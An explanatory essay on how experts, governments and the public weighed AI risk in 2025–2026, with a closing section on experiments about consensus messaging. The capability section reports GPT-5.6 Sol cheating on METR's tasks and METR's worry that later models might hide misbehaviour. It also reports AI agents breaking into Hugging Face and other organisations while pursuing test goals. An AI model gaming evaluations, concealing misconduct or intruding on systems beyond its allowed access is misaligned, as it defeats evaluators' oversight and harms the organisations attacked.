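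The arrangement borrows from the climate panel but gives governments less say, since they comment on drafts but do not approve the text line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states in a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual contributor or any supporting government, although the chair has ultimate responsibility for it. Ministers therefore cannot strike out sentences and do not have to defend them. The British government's AI Security Institute and Mila, the Montreal institute that Bengio founded, provide the staff.

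The writers also accept sources that have not been peer reviewed, because journals publish too slowly for this field. They judge for themselves whether a source is original, influential and open about its methods and limits.

They wrote openly in the interim report that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", about what AI can do, its risks and how to reduce them. In the 2025 edition they agreed that existing systems could not yet escape human control, but reported that some experts think such an escape implausible, some think it likely, and others think it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. This shared account of the risk is honest, but it has no fixed scale of likelihood like the climate panel's, so a reader can't easily tell from one edition to the next whether experts have become more worried.

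They also found some points of agreement. One concerns the release of a model's weights, which lets anyone run and alter the model. Developers dispute whether to do this, but there is broad consensus that people should judge a release by its *marginal* risk, the danger it adds to what someone could already do with a search engine or an older model. Experts still disagree about how large that risk is.

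Keeping up with the technology proved the hardest problem. The climate panel can take six or seven years over an assessment because the physics of carbon dioxide stays much the same in that time, but AI moves faster. The writers finished the first full edition in early December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, on tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio had to add a note about it before publication. By the autumn of 2025 he and his colleagues had concluded that an annual report could not keep up, and they began issuing shorter "key updates" between editions. The October update covered advances in capabilities, including AI systems that spend longer reasoning before they answer, and the November update covered safeguards.

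### The proposal for NeurIPS

Bommasani, a Stanford researcher who helped write the 2025 report, thinks it collects what experts already agree on rather than forming a consensus. He wants someone to bring experts together until they agree on more. He proposes that NeurIPS do this because it draws more than 16,000 people and represents the field better than any government meeting.

He suggests starting small, with a standing working group, a track for papers on policy, and debates at the conference with surveys before and after. These would address technical questions. European law, for example, requires developers of the most powerful models to test them by methods "reflecting the state of the art", but nobody has settled which methods those are. Governments also need a way to decide which models to regulate. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a threshold of 10²⁶ calculations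 used in training. Some researchers defend such thresholds, some consider them a poor measure of danger, and others would use them only alongside other criteria.

Bommasani expects two main objections. Many researchers will say that a scientific conference should stay out of policy. He answers that NeurIPS already accepts papers on policy and has widened its scope many times. Others will say that the field is too divided, since some experts expect AI to replace all human labour by 2027 and others consider it a normal technology. He replies that climate scientists once disagreed fiercely too, and that people with opposite fears may all want better measurements.

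This reply is sensible but limited. The biologists at Asilomar also reached agreement by keeping to laboratory safety and leaving out the larger questions. But Bommasani concedes that experts disagree most about extreme risks, and that a search for consensus tends to play those risks down. Experts at a conference could agree on how to test models without reaching any conclusion about whether anyone should build superintelligence.

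### From Bletchley to Delhi

The summit that commissioned Bengio's report, held at Bletchley in 2023, was the first of a series. There, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The American vice president, Kamala Harris, used the occasion to call for attention to "the full spectrum of AI risk", including threats to individuals as well as to humanity as a whole. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish plans for handling severe risks.

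The hosts of the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, called it the AI Action Summit and gave much more time to investment and jobs. Harris's successor, J.D. Vance, told the delegates, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and said he had come to talk about opportunity. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration, and the same week Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

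Researchers had not become less worried in the meantime. The median answer to AI Impacts' general question was 5% in the autumn of 2023 and 10% in December 2024, two months before Vance spoke. The warning weakened, at least at the summits, although no new finding had corrected it. Governments had changed, and so had their view of what they might lose by falling behind. The one-sentence statement was compatible with this new view, since a government could call reducing the risk of extinction a priority and still decide that the greater danger was letting a rival build the technology first.

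In February 2026 India held the AI Impact Summit in Delhi, about two weeks after the second edition of Bengio's report came out. Safety was one of seven themes, alongside others such as skills, inclusion and access to computing power. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration. Most of these countries have no company that could build the most advanced systems, and had good reason to ask first whether their citizens could use them.

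## Artificial intelligence: capability claims and public warnings in 2025 and 2026

In 2026 AI companies released new models every few weeks, nearly every one with a capability claim, a public statement of what a technology can do now or will soon be able to do. These repeated claims make a shared account of risk harder to maintain, because people argue about timing again after every launch.

A warning about AI can be right even if the forecast of when the danger will arrive is wrong. Someone who expected dangerous systems in 2027 and then sees a weak model has a reason to push the date back, but no new reason to doubt that a very capable system might resist being switched off. In public debate, however, people tend to treat a disappointing launch as proof that the whole warning was hype and an impressive one as proof that disaster is close, though neither shows whether anyone can control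 very capable systems.

### The reception of GPT-5

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, after more than two years of anticipation. The company's chief executive, Sam Altman, compared using the model to talking to an expert with a doctorate. Within a day, users were posting its simple mistakes, laughing at a bar chart in the launch presentation whose bars did not match their numbers, and asking for the old model back. Part of the trouble was that the software meant to pass hard questions to a stronger version of the model had broken down on the first day.

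Two days after the launch, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that pessimists had expected one leading model to improve itself and leave its rivals far behind, whereas the leading companies' models were performing about equally well. This was a fair point against that scenario, but it did not address the danger of misuse or of several companies building uncontrollable systems at about the same pace.

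Measurements gave little support to the idea that progress had stalled. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that GPT-5 could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 17 minutes. This was better than any earlier model METR had tested, and the improvement was roughly in line with the trend. Disappointed users were instead comparing GPT-5 with what they had been led to expect.

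### Astra's two scores

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it announced a nearly perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%.

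The difference came from the harness, the software around a model that controls which information is kept between steps and which tools the model can use. In ARC Prize's standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condense long sessions. The second harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% in the second harness, 34 points above its best result in the standard one.

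News reports mostly compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that Sol had scored its 7.8% in the standard harness, and admits that TNW's own launch coverage had made the same mistake. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still an eightfold improvement. OpenAI had reason to know how much the harness mattered, because in July it had published *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which includes a game where Sol solved all six levels in OpenAI's harness, while no leading model had got past the first in the official one.

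The lower score is better for ranking models because they all get the same equipment. The higher score is probably more relevant to danger, because anyone who wanted to do harm with Astra would use the best available software, and any developer can use those features.

ARC Prize's own statements were also easy to quote selectively. In OpenAI's launch post, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said Astra was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". The foundation wrote on its page that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". The two statements are consistent because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and much human work has neither. The foundation also admitted it had wrongly expected AI to need more moves than people even when it won. Astra used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels.

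Fortune compared saved copies of OpenAI's launch post and found that five numbers had changed after publication, TNW reports. Astra's rate of made-up answers went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. OpenAI said that most such tests vary by a few percentage points from run to run. That is a reasonable explanation for small changes, but anyone who read the post while it showed 2% would have thought the error rate was about half as high.

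### Three time horizons for one model

METR's 50% time horizon is the length of task that a model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the model worked for ten hours. METR normally gives a model more than 100 software tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a day, and estimates the horizon from which tasks the model completes.

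In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol broke the rules of METR's tasks more often than any public model METR had tested in the same harness (METR, 2026). METR calls this cheating and usually counts it as failure, but it also calculated the results under two other scoring rules.

| How METR scores a cheating attempt | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
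| Leaves it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

At 40 hours a week, 270 hours is nearly seven weeks of work. The upper end of the middle interval, 11,400 hours, is about five and a half years. That interval is so wide because leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the long tasks, which were the most informative.

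METR called none of the three results in this table robust, though anyone could have based a headline on them. The first would suggest that progress had paused, since it put Sol only about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its newer Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. The last would suggest that an AI system could now do more than a month's work on its own. METR concluded from the long-term trend and other test scores, some of which came from OpenAI, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

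METR disclosed that OpenAI had the right to review the report and could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. METR said the review had changed none of its conclusions, but it told readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

METR also found the model's misbehaviour somewhat reassuring. Sol broke rules openly enough for people to notice, which suggested that they would notice something worse. METR wrote that it might become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to hide it. A sceptic could object that good and bad behaviour then both count as evidence of danger. That objection would be fair if METR had no way to tell a reformed model from a deceptive one. METR says evaluators cannot do this in a traditional pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

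### A proof announced before anyone had checked it

AI companies had already got some mathematical claims wrong, although such claims should be easier to settle. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a manager at OpenAI, wrote that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists these problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to a report reposted on SoylentNews. On his site "open" meant only that he knew of no solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions he had missed. A month later another company, Harmonic, said its system had solved an Erdős problem, and a computer confirmed the proof. The system turned out to have solved the easier of two versions of the problem, according to Spektrum's *KI-Beweis* (2025).

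The claims of autumn 2026 were much larger. On 6 October OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company took three of them down within a day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) attributes the withdrawals to a wrong sign in a central argument that two other manuscripts relied on, and reports that OpenAI revised fourteen more. People had barely begun to check the rest. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty in his own specialty, thought seven of them relevant, and found only one that a computer had formally verified.

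On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. It was the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics. He published a four-page note instead of a normal paper, along with 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check.

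No person could read all of that. Lean checks a proof with a small program called the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from basic axioms. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in the others, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. People then need to check only whether the statement in the code really is the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford University raised this point in *Century-old maths riddle on prime numbers 'solved' with AI, claims Anthropic mathematician* (2026), where he put the chance that the proof was right at 98 to 99%.

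About a day after the claim, on 21 November, the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain the language and its library of mathematics, ran several independent checkers and certified both the statement and the proof, as Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports. Alpöge then caused some confusion by admitting he had been joking when he said the written proof ran to 250,000 pages, but this did not affect the code. Colleagues at Anthropic cut it to 76,000 lines, and an outside mathematician finished checking the short version on 26 November, according to Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

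On 4 December the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) welcomed the formally verified proof and said that a "rigorous human understanding" of it was still to come. The institute has not awarded its $1 million prize for the problem. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Him Solve Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that the prize rules require publication and at least two years of scrutiny. Some mathematicians also disliked how Alpöge released the proof. Brian Conrad criticised him for releasing it without fully understanding it.

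Distrusting this announcement because of the Erdős episode would have been a mistake, and most forecasters were wrong too. Superforecasters, people with a strong record in prediction contests, had estimated a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the institute's prize problems by the end of the year, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

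The proof's implications for danger are much less clear. Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the proof to a private company announcing a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, too weak for a bomb but made by a process that could enrich it further. He argued that the same methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitively test, including building better AI. thezvi quotes his remarks in full in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. Understanding AI considers the possibility that AI might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

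Both could be right. A program can check immediately whether a step in a proof is valid, so a model can fail thousands of times without losing much time. Some AI research can be tested just as quickly, and Yudkowsky's argument is strong there. Few tasks in business or politics can be tested this way, and there is no quick test for the claim that matters most in this debate, that people will lose control of AI.

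### From the July break-in to Wang's statement

Events prompted the public warnings of 2026 as much as test scores did. In July hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated to exploit security gaps at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, while pursuing a goal in a test. Big Technology, a newsletter on the industry, calls this a glimpse of what many in Silicon Valley fear. At the end of the month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency. In these incidents AI systems did harm while pursuing a goal that people had given them, which strengthened the case about how AI could become dangerous. The incidents were weak evidence about extinction, because killing everyone would take far more than breaking into a website.

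In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Altman agreed and Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. This was a change from March 2023, when no leading laboratory had accepted the pause letter. But Anthropic and Altman committed only to letting in evaluators, which a company can do without slowing down. Three days later, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown.

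More than 20 researchers published a paper the same month on how fast AI might come to develop itself. According to the Brazilian magazine Exame, some of their extrapolations, which they called tentative, suggested that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Such a forecast depends on measuring current systems well, and METR had found in June that it could not measure Sol well.

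Two days after the Riemann announcement, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted an essay that began "Superintelligence is arriving." He wrote that the next year would greatly affect humanity's future and that people could hardly expect to control AI that improved itself without limits. He also attacked the "lazy" view in his industry that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only question is how to make it safely. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him at length.

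Wang based much of his argument about timing on the proof. ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026) quotes him as calling AI research "much less intellectually demanding than solving the Riemann Hypothesis". He concluded that AI would soon automate such research. This conclusion is hasty, because a research project can be easier to understand than a famous proof and still take months of expensive experiments. Wang himself listed experimentation among the gaps that remain.

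Wang's remedy was even vaguer. He wanted companies to take "meaningfully different actions" from their "default path", but Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes that he did not say whether Meta was on that path. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, collected the replies. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, complained that Wang had not offered to slow Meta down or asked the government to step in. Fithian proposed immediately stopping the training of new frontier models and negotiating an agreement with China. In a follow-up post, Wang pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months and that Zuckerberg had asked all laboratories to devote most of their computing power to customers instead of to AI that improves itself.

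Wang said superintelligence was coming, but Musk went further, writing the same day that "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived", according to Mint's *Elon Musk says ‘super intelligence has arrived’ as Meta AI chief warns*.

### Dismissals, and the charge of marketing

The most powerful critics mainly rejected the remedy. In mid-September Trump said that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", Axios reported, and he later vowed never to "stifle" the technology. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in June 2025 that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said, and accused him of thinking AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains large models, so Huang would lose money if they slowed down. This financial interest is a reason to check his arguments, though it does not refute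 them.

A more popular charge is that the warnings are advertising, because a product that might end the world must be very powerful. The newsletter Big Technology disagrees, concluding, "If it's a marketing attempt, it's a massive failure." OpenAI and Anthropic planned to sell shares and needed fast growth to justify their valuations. Politicians were already using the researchers' warnings to call for hearings and pauses, and a company that wanted to attract investors would be unlikely to invite a moratorium.

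Events have weakened this argument. On 19 November Anthropic held the largest stock-market launch in history, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*, after months of warnings from its own staff and chief executive. The warnings evidently did not frighten investors away. But a sincere warning doesn't have to harm the company it comes from, so the launch doesn't show that the warnings were advertising.

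The charge is stronger against some speakers than others. An executive who warns about AI while continuing to build it may gain attention and influence over the rules, while a researcher who leaves before his equity vests gives up that equity. Big Technology notes that people who resign in public can still gain podcast appearances, book deals and jobs with campaign groups, but adds that this does not make their warnings false. The timing of the Riemann proof raised similar suspicions. Alpöge published it the day after the share launch, so buyers in the initial sale had to decide without knowing about it. He had told Amodei about the proof five days earlier, and wrote that there had been "a constraint to respect" and that the timing was "horrible".

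### Percentages and present harms

Big Technology also argues that nobody can quantify the risk of AI killing humanity, and that laboratory employees who put it at 10% or more are making a guess look like mathematics. Surveys of AI researchers partly support this, since the median answer doubled when the question named a mechanism. Politicians still use the numbers as if they were measurements. When Common Dreams reported Senator Bernie Sanders's appeal to Geoffrey Hinton's authority in November, it cited Hinton's figure of 10 to 20% without mentioning that Hinton's own estimate is higher.

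The newsletter is right that 10% is not knowledge, but that doesn't support an estimate of 0%. A government that refuses to use any number and does nothing is treating the risk as small, which is also a guess. It would be more honest to describe the estimates as personal judgments and report how widely they vary.

Other critics want attention on people instead of machines. "The risk isn't the software. It's the technofascists," the physicist Chanda Prescod-Weinstein wrote in reply to the alarm over Wang's essay, adding that there was no risk of superintelligence coming. Common Dreams makes a similar case without that claim about superintelligence, noting that existing systems can already support mass surveillance, automated warfare and the monitoring of workers. A government could act on these concerns without settling whether Prescod-Weinstein is right about superintelligence. They compete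 with the warnings about extinction mainly for time and attention.

### What Americans told pollsters

Polls by Gallup, the Pew Research Center, YouGov, the Future of Life Institute and NBC News put quite different questions to Americans.

| Poll | Date | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | April–May 2025 | Should the government keep rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly, or should AI develop as quickly as possible? | 80% keep rules, 9% develop quickly |
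| Pew | June 2025 | Does the increased use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
| YouGov | Mid-2025 | How concerned are you that AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth? | 43% very or somewhat concerned |
| Future of Life Institute | September–October 2025 | When, if ever, should anyone develop superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |
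| NBC News | March 2026 | Do the risks of AI outweigh its benefits? | 57% yes, 34% benefits outweigh risks |

A campaigner could quote the first row as support for regulating superintelligence, but most of the people who wanted rules may have been thinking about their data. Many more people wanted safety rules than worried about extinction. The institute that found 64% against building superhuman AI without proof of safety was also campaigning for a ban, and its question combined two very different policies, "not until it is safe" and "never".

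In Pew's surveys, the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 52% in 2023, the first year after ChatGPT appeared, and has stayed near half since. This suggests that opinion shifted more when chatbots entered ordinary life than when later models launched. All five polls in the table predate July 2026, so they cannot show whether the break-in or the warnings that followed changed anyone's mind.

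### Promises, laws and parties

In the United States, the warnings of 2026 have so far produced promises. On 29 September, Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed an accord on internal controls and outside audits. NDTV's *Meta AI Chief Alexandr Wang Warns Of 'Superintelligence'* (2026) describes it as voluntary, and no court can enforce it. All the companies except Nvidia had already promised at the Seoul summit in 2024 to publish safety plans. The addition of outside auditors is an improvement if they are free to publish what they find, but METR's contract with OpenAI shows why that is uncertain.

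The binding American rules come from the states and predate the events of summer 2026. California passed a law in September 2025 that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York passed a similar law that takes effect in January 2027. The European Union, by contrast, postponed its main duties for high-risk AI systems in July 2026, until December 2027 and August 2028.

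The strongest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September. The bill would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist, and create a cabinet-level agency to oversee the technology. After Wang's post, Representative Yassamin Ansari said that Congress could not wait until 2027. Hinton had recently said that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

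In 2025 AI was not yet a party issue for most Americans. Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, and that July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. Elected politicians have since begun to divide along party lines. Casar and Ansari are Democrats, and Sanders, an independent who votes with them, called on "the new Democratic majority" to ban superintelligence, halt new data centres and stop "the greed of the Big Tech oligarchs". A voter who fears superintelligence but likes large companies would have to accept all three. The division is incomplete, since Josh Hawley, the senator who opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, is a Republican.

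## Experiments on telling the public that experts agree or disagree

Campaigners on climate change have long hoped that people would support action if they knew how many scientists agree about the cause. For more than a decade, psychologists have tested this by giving people a consensus message, such as "97% of climate scientists think humans are changing the climate", and then asking for their opinions. The message reliably improves people's estimates of how many scientists agree. It changes their own beliefs about the climate much less, and researchers dispute whether it changes support for policy at all.

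### The gateway belief model

According to the *gateway belief model*, people who learn that more scientists agree than they had thought become more certain that the climate is changing and that humans are the cause, and they worry more. These changes then make them more willing to support public action. The model assumes that the message affects support only through these steps.

In *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015), van der Linden, Leiserowitz and colleagues tested the effect of a consensus message on 1,104 Americans. Participants answered the same questions at the start and end of a survey. In between, most read the message in a form such as plain text, a pie chart or a metaphor, while a control group did not. The average estimate of scientific agreement rose from 67% to 80%. Belief in climate change, belief that humans cause it and worry about it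 each rose by about 4 points on a 100-point scale, and support for action rose by 1.7 points. Republicans responded more than Democrats, perhaps partly because their initial answers were lower.

Kahan (2017) reanalysed the data in *The "Gateway Belief" illusion* and found that people who read the message did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action. The control group comparison matters because people may change their answers just because the survey made them think about the subject.

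The model's published figures also imply a very small effect on support. Each link has a coefficient, which is the number of points one answer rises when the answer before it rises by one point. The message raised perceived agreement by 12.8 points, and multiplying along each route from there to support gives:

Through belief in climate change: 12.8 × 0.12 × 0.08 ≈ 0.12

Through belief in human causation: 12.8 × 0.15 × 0.08 ≈ 0.15

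Through worry: 12.8 × (0.07 + 0.12 × 0.07 + 0.15 × 0.13) × 0.19 ≈ 0.24

The total effect on support is about half a point out of 100. Kahan and van der Linden were therefore arguing about whether one message has that effect or none, and a survey of 1,104 people is too small to tell. Van der Linden and colleagues had already answered part of this criticism. They had used a single message, and thought a real campaign would repeat it many times through people the audience trusts. They also conceded that their experiment might overstate the effect, because people hear conflicting claims outside a survey.

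The evidence for the later links in the model is weaker than the evidence for the first, because the researchers randomly assigned who read the message but could not randomly assign who started to worry. People whose worry rose during the survey may have become more supportive for some other reason.

### Larger trials

Van Stekelenburg, Schaap and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific-Consensus Communication About Contested Science*, combined 43 experiments on climate change, genetically modified food and vaccination. They measured effects in standard deviations so that they could compare surveys with different scales. One exposure to a consensus message raised perceived agreement among experts by 0.55 and belief in the scientific claim by 0.12. The effects were very similar for climate change and genetically modified food, but there were too few experiments on vaccination to judge the effects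 there.

Nearly all the earlier climate experiments had taken place in the United States and a few other rich countries. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) recruited 10,527 people on six continents for *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*. Before reading anything, participants underestimated the 97% figure by about 12 points on average. A third then read the usual message, a third read a version adding that 88% of climate experts call the situation a crisis, and a third read something unrelated. This table shows the effect of the usual message. The last column shows where the average person who read it would rank among 100 people who had not, counting up from the lowest answer and assuming that answers follow a bell curve.

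| What the researchers measured | Effect in standard deviations | Position among 100 non-readers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of scientists' agreement | 0.47 | 68th |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 | 54th |
| Belief that the climate is changing | 0.06 | 52nd |
| Worry | 0.05 | 52nd |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | 51st |

The evidence leaned slightly against any effect on support. Većkalov and colleagues note that some studies, mostly American, have found an effect. Their own samples were unrepresentative, since 68% of participants had a university degree.

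Adding the 88% figure made people more confident about how many experts see a crisis, but it did not make them more worried or more supportive of action. Participants had already guessed the figure to within about 4 points on average, so they had little to learn from it. Većkalov and colleagues also suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade, because earlier research found that even a little visible dissent can weaken such a message.

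*A meta-analytic structural equation analysis of the Gateway Belief Model* (2025), which pools nine studies with 12,975 participants, reaches the more favourable conclusion that consensus messages do increase support for action. Van der Linden, who helped devise the model, is one of the paper's four authors, according to the University of Cambridge's *Gateway Belief Model* page. The result is compatible with the 27-country trial because the pooled analysis traces an effect through belief and worry, and such an effect can be detectable even when a plain comparison of people who did and didn't read the message shows almost no difference. The plain comparison is the relevant one for a campaigner who wants votes for a carbon tax.

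Vaccine studies are similarly mixed. In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, 163 people who read a consensus message supported vaccines 0.44 standard deviations more than 43 people who did not. That difference is sizeable, but with only 43 people in the control group, chance could account for much of it. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* describes later experiments in which a message raised perceived consensus by about 10 points. People who thought more scientists agreed were more likely to support vaccination, but the experiments gave no evidence that raising perceived consensus increased support.

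The best result for consensus messages comes from a trial that measured what people did. In 2021 Vojtěch Bartoš and colleagues told a random part of a Czech sample that about 90% of the country's doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines. Most people had guessed about half. Vaccination was about 4 percentage points higher in the informed group, and the difference lasted for nine months. *Interventions Based on Social Norms Could Benefit From Considering Adversarial Information Environments* cites the trial as a sign of how widely consensus messages can work. Conditions in the Czech trial were more favorable than in the climate trials, because participants' guesses were about 40 points too low instead of 12 and each participant could act on the information by making an appointment.

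*Simple Messages Help Set the Record Straight about Scientific Agreement* (Myers, Maibach and colleagues, 2015) reports that Americans gave higher estimates of scientific agreement after reading a message that stated it as a number than after reading a description without one. Explaining first what scientists mean by a consensus may also help. Newswise's *Understanding Scientific Consensus May Correct Misperceptions About GMOs but Not Climate Change* reports that this explanation changed beliefs about the safety of genetically modified food but had less effect on beliefs about the climate.

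### What people conclude about the scientists

When 97% of scientists agree, it may be because they have found the truth or because they share a bias. Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from and about scientists*, asked Americans to imagine that 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed. At each level, participants rated how strongly they believed in human-caused climate change and how skilled and biased they thought the scientists on each side were. The main results come from a control group of 847 people who received no other information.

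Belief rose by 0.24 points for each extra point of agreement, so going from 50% to 97% added about 11 points. When more scientists agreed, participants rated those in the majority as more skilled but also as more biased. These inferences explained about 45% of the effect on belief in the main sample, 40% in a second and only 9% in a third, so the share depends on who is asked and how. In all three samples, inferences about skill mattered most.

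Individual responses varied widely around the averages. About a quarter of participants believed less in human-caused climate change at 99% agreement than at 50%. When agreement went from 97% to 99%, 54% lowered their belief. Some of that is probably noise, since anyone who moves a slider five times will sometimes stop a little lower by accident. But it can be reasonable to suspect near-unanimity, as in Boaz Miller's imaginary case of tobacco scientists who all agree because the same companies pay them.

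Orchinik and colleagues tried to reduce the suspicion by giving another group a paragraph on the long history of climate science. The paragraph raised belief by a further 2.4 points on average, although it contained nothing about how likely human-caused climate change was. A paragraph on how scientific institutions limit bias had no clear effect on belief.

Critics who stress group identity think telling people that experts agree addresses the wrong problem. In 2011 Kahan, Hank Jenkins-Smith and Donald Braman showed Americans fictional scientists with excellent credentials and asked whether each was an expert. Participants mostly said yes when the scientist's position suited people with their values and no when it did not. Kahan also argued that years of publicity about the climate consensus had barely changed what Americans believed about it. If he is right, a conservative who hears the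 97% figure may reject it as propaganda, or even become less convinced of climate change.

The trials do not support the prediction that consensus messages push people away from the experts' view. In *Climate Change Consensus Messages May Cause Reactance in Conservatives*, Rode, Dent and Ditto (2022) combined 20 experiments with a total of 19,200 participants. They found no evidence that the messages backfire, though they accepted that the messages may irritate some conservatives. In the 27-country trial, people on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of expert agreement slightly more than others did, probably because their initial estimates were less accurate. The result for belief was different in a study of some 60 countries, cited by Orchinik and colleagues, in which consensus messages worked only on liberals.

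Identity may still explain why the effect does not extend to people's views on policy. A voter can learn that nearly all climate scientists agree and still oppose a carbon tax, because the scientists' agreement does not cover taxes. The trials also tell people accurately how many experts agree, whereas in ordinary life people meet experts one at a time and decide which to believe, as they did in Kahan's 2011 experiment.

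### When experts disagree in public

In 2016 the psychologist Derek Koehler published experiments on false balance. Participants read how many economists on a panel agreed or disagreed with various claims. The panel was nearly unanimous on some claims and split on others. One group saw only the counts, and another also saw a comment from one economist on each side.

People who read the paired comments perceived less agreement overall and had more trouble telling the nearly unanimous questions from the divided ones. They were also less likely to think that the experts agreed enough to guide government policy, even when almost all of them agreed. These readers could see the expert counts throughout, so readers of ordinary news, who rarely see a count, may well be misled more. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* mentions other experiments in which people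 perceived less agreement after reading news that gave sceptics too much space.

A petition disputing a consensus can cancel the effect of telling people about it. *Inoculating the Public against Misinformation about Climate Change* reports an experiment using a real petition that claims more than 31,000 American scientists reject human-caused climate change. Telling participants that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change raised their estimates of scientific agreement by about 20 percentage points. When participants also saw the petition, the gain disappeared. A warning that some groups try to mislead the public preserved about a third of the gain. A fuller warning that also explained what was wrong with the petition preserved about two-thirds.

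*The gateway (mis)belief model* tests whether misinformation, like consensus messages, affects support by changing perceived agreement. According to PsyPost's summary, *New evidence for the gateway misbelief model*, participants who read misinformation after a consensus message lowered their estimates of agreement and, to a lesser extent, their belief in climate change, but the effects on worry and support were inconsistent. False claims about the consensus, like true ones, thus seem to change perceived agreement more reliably than support.

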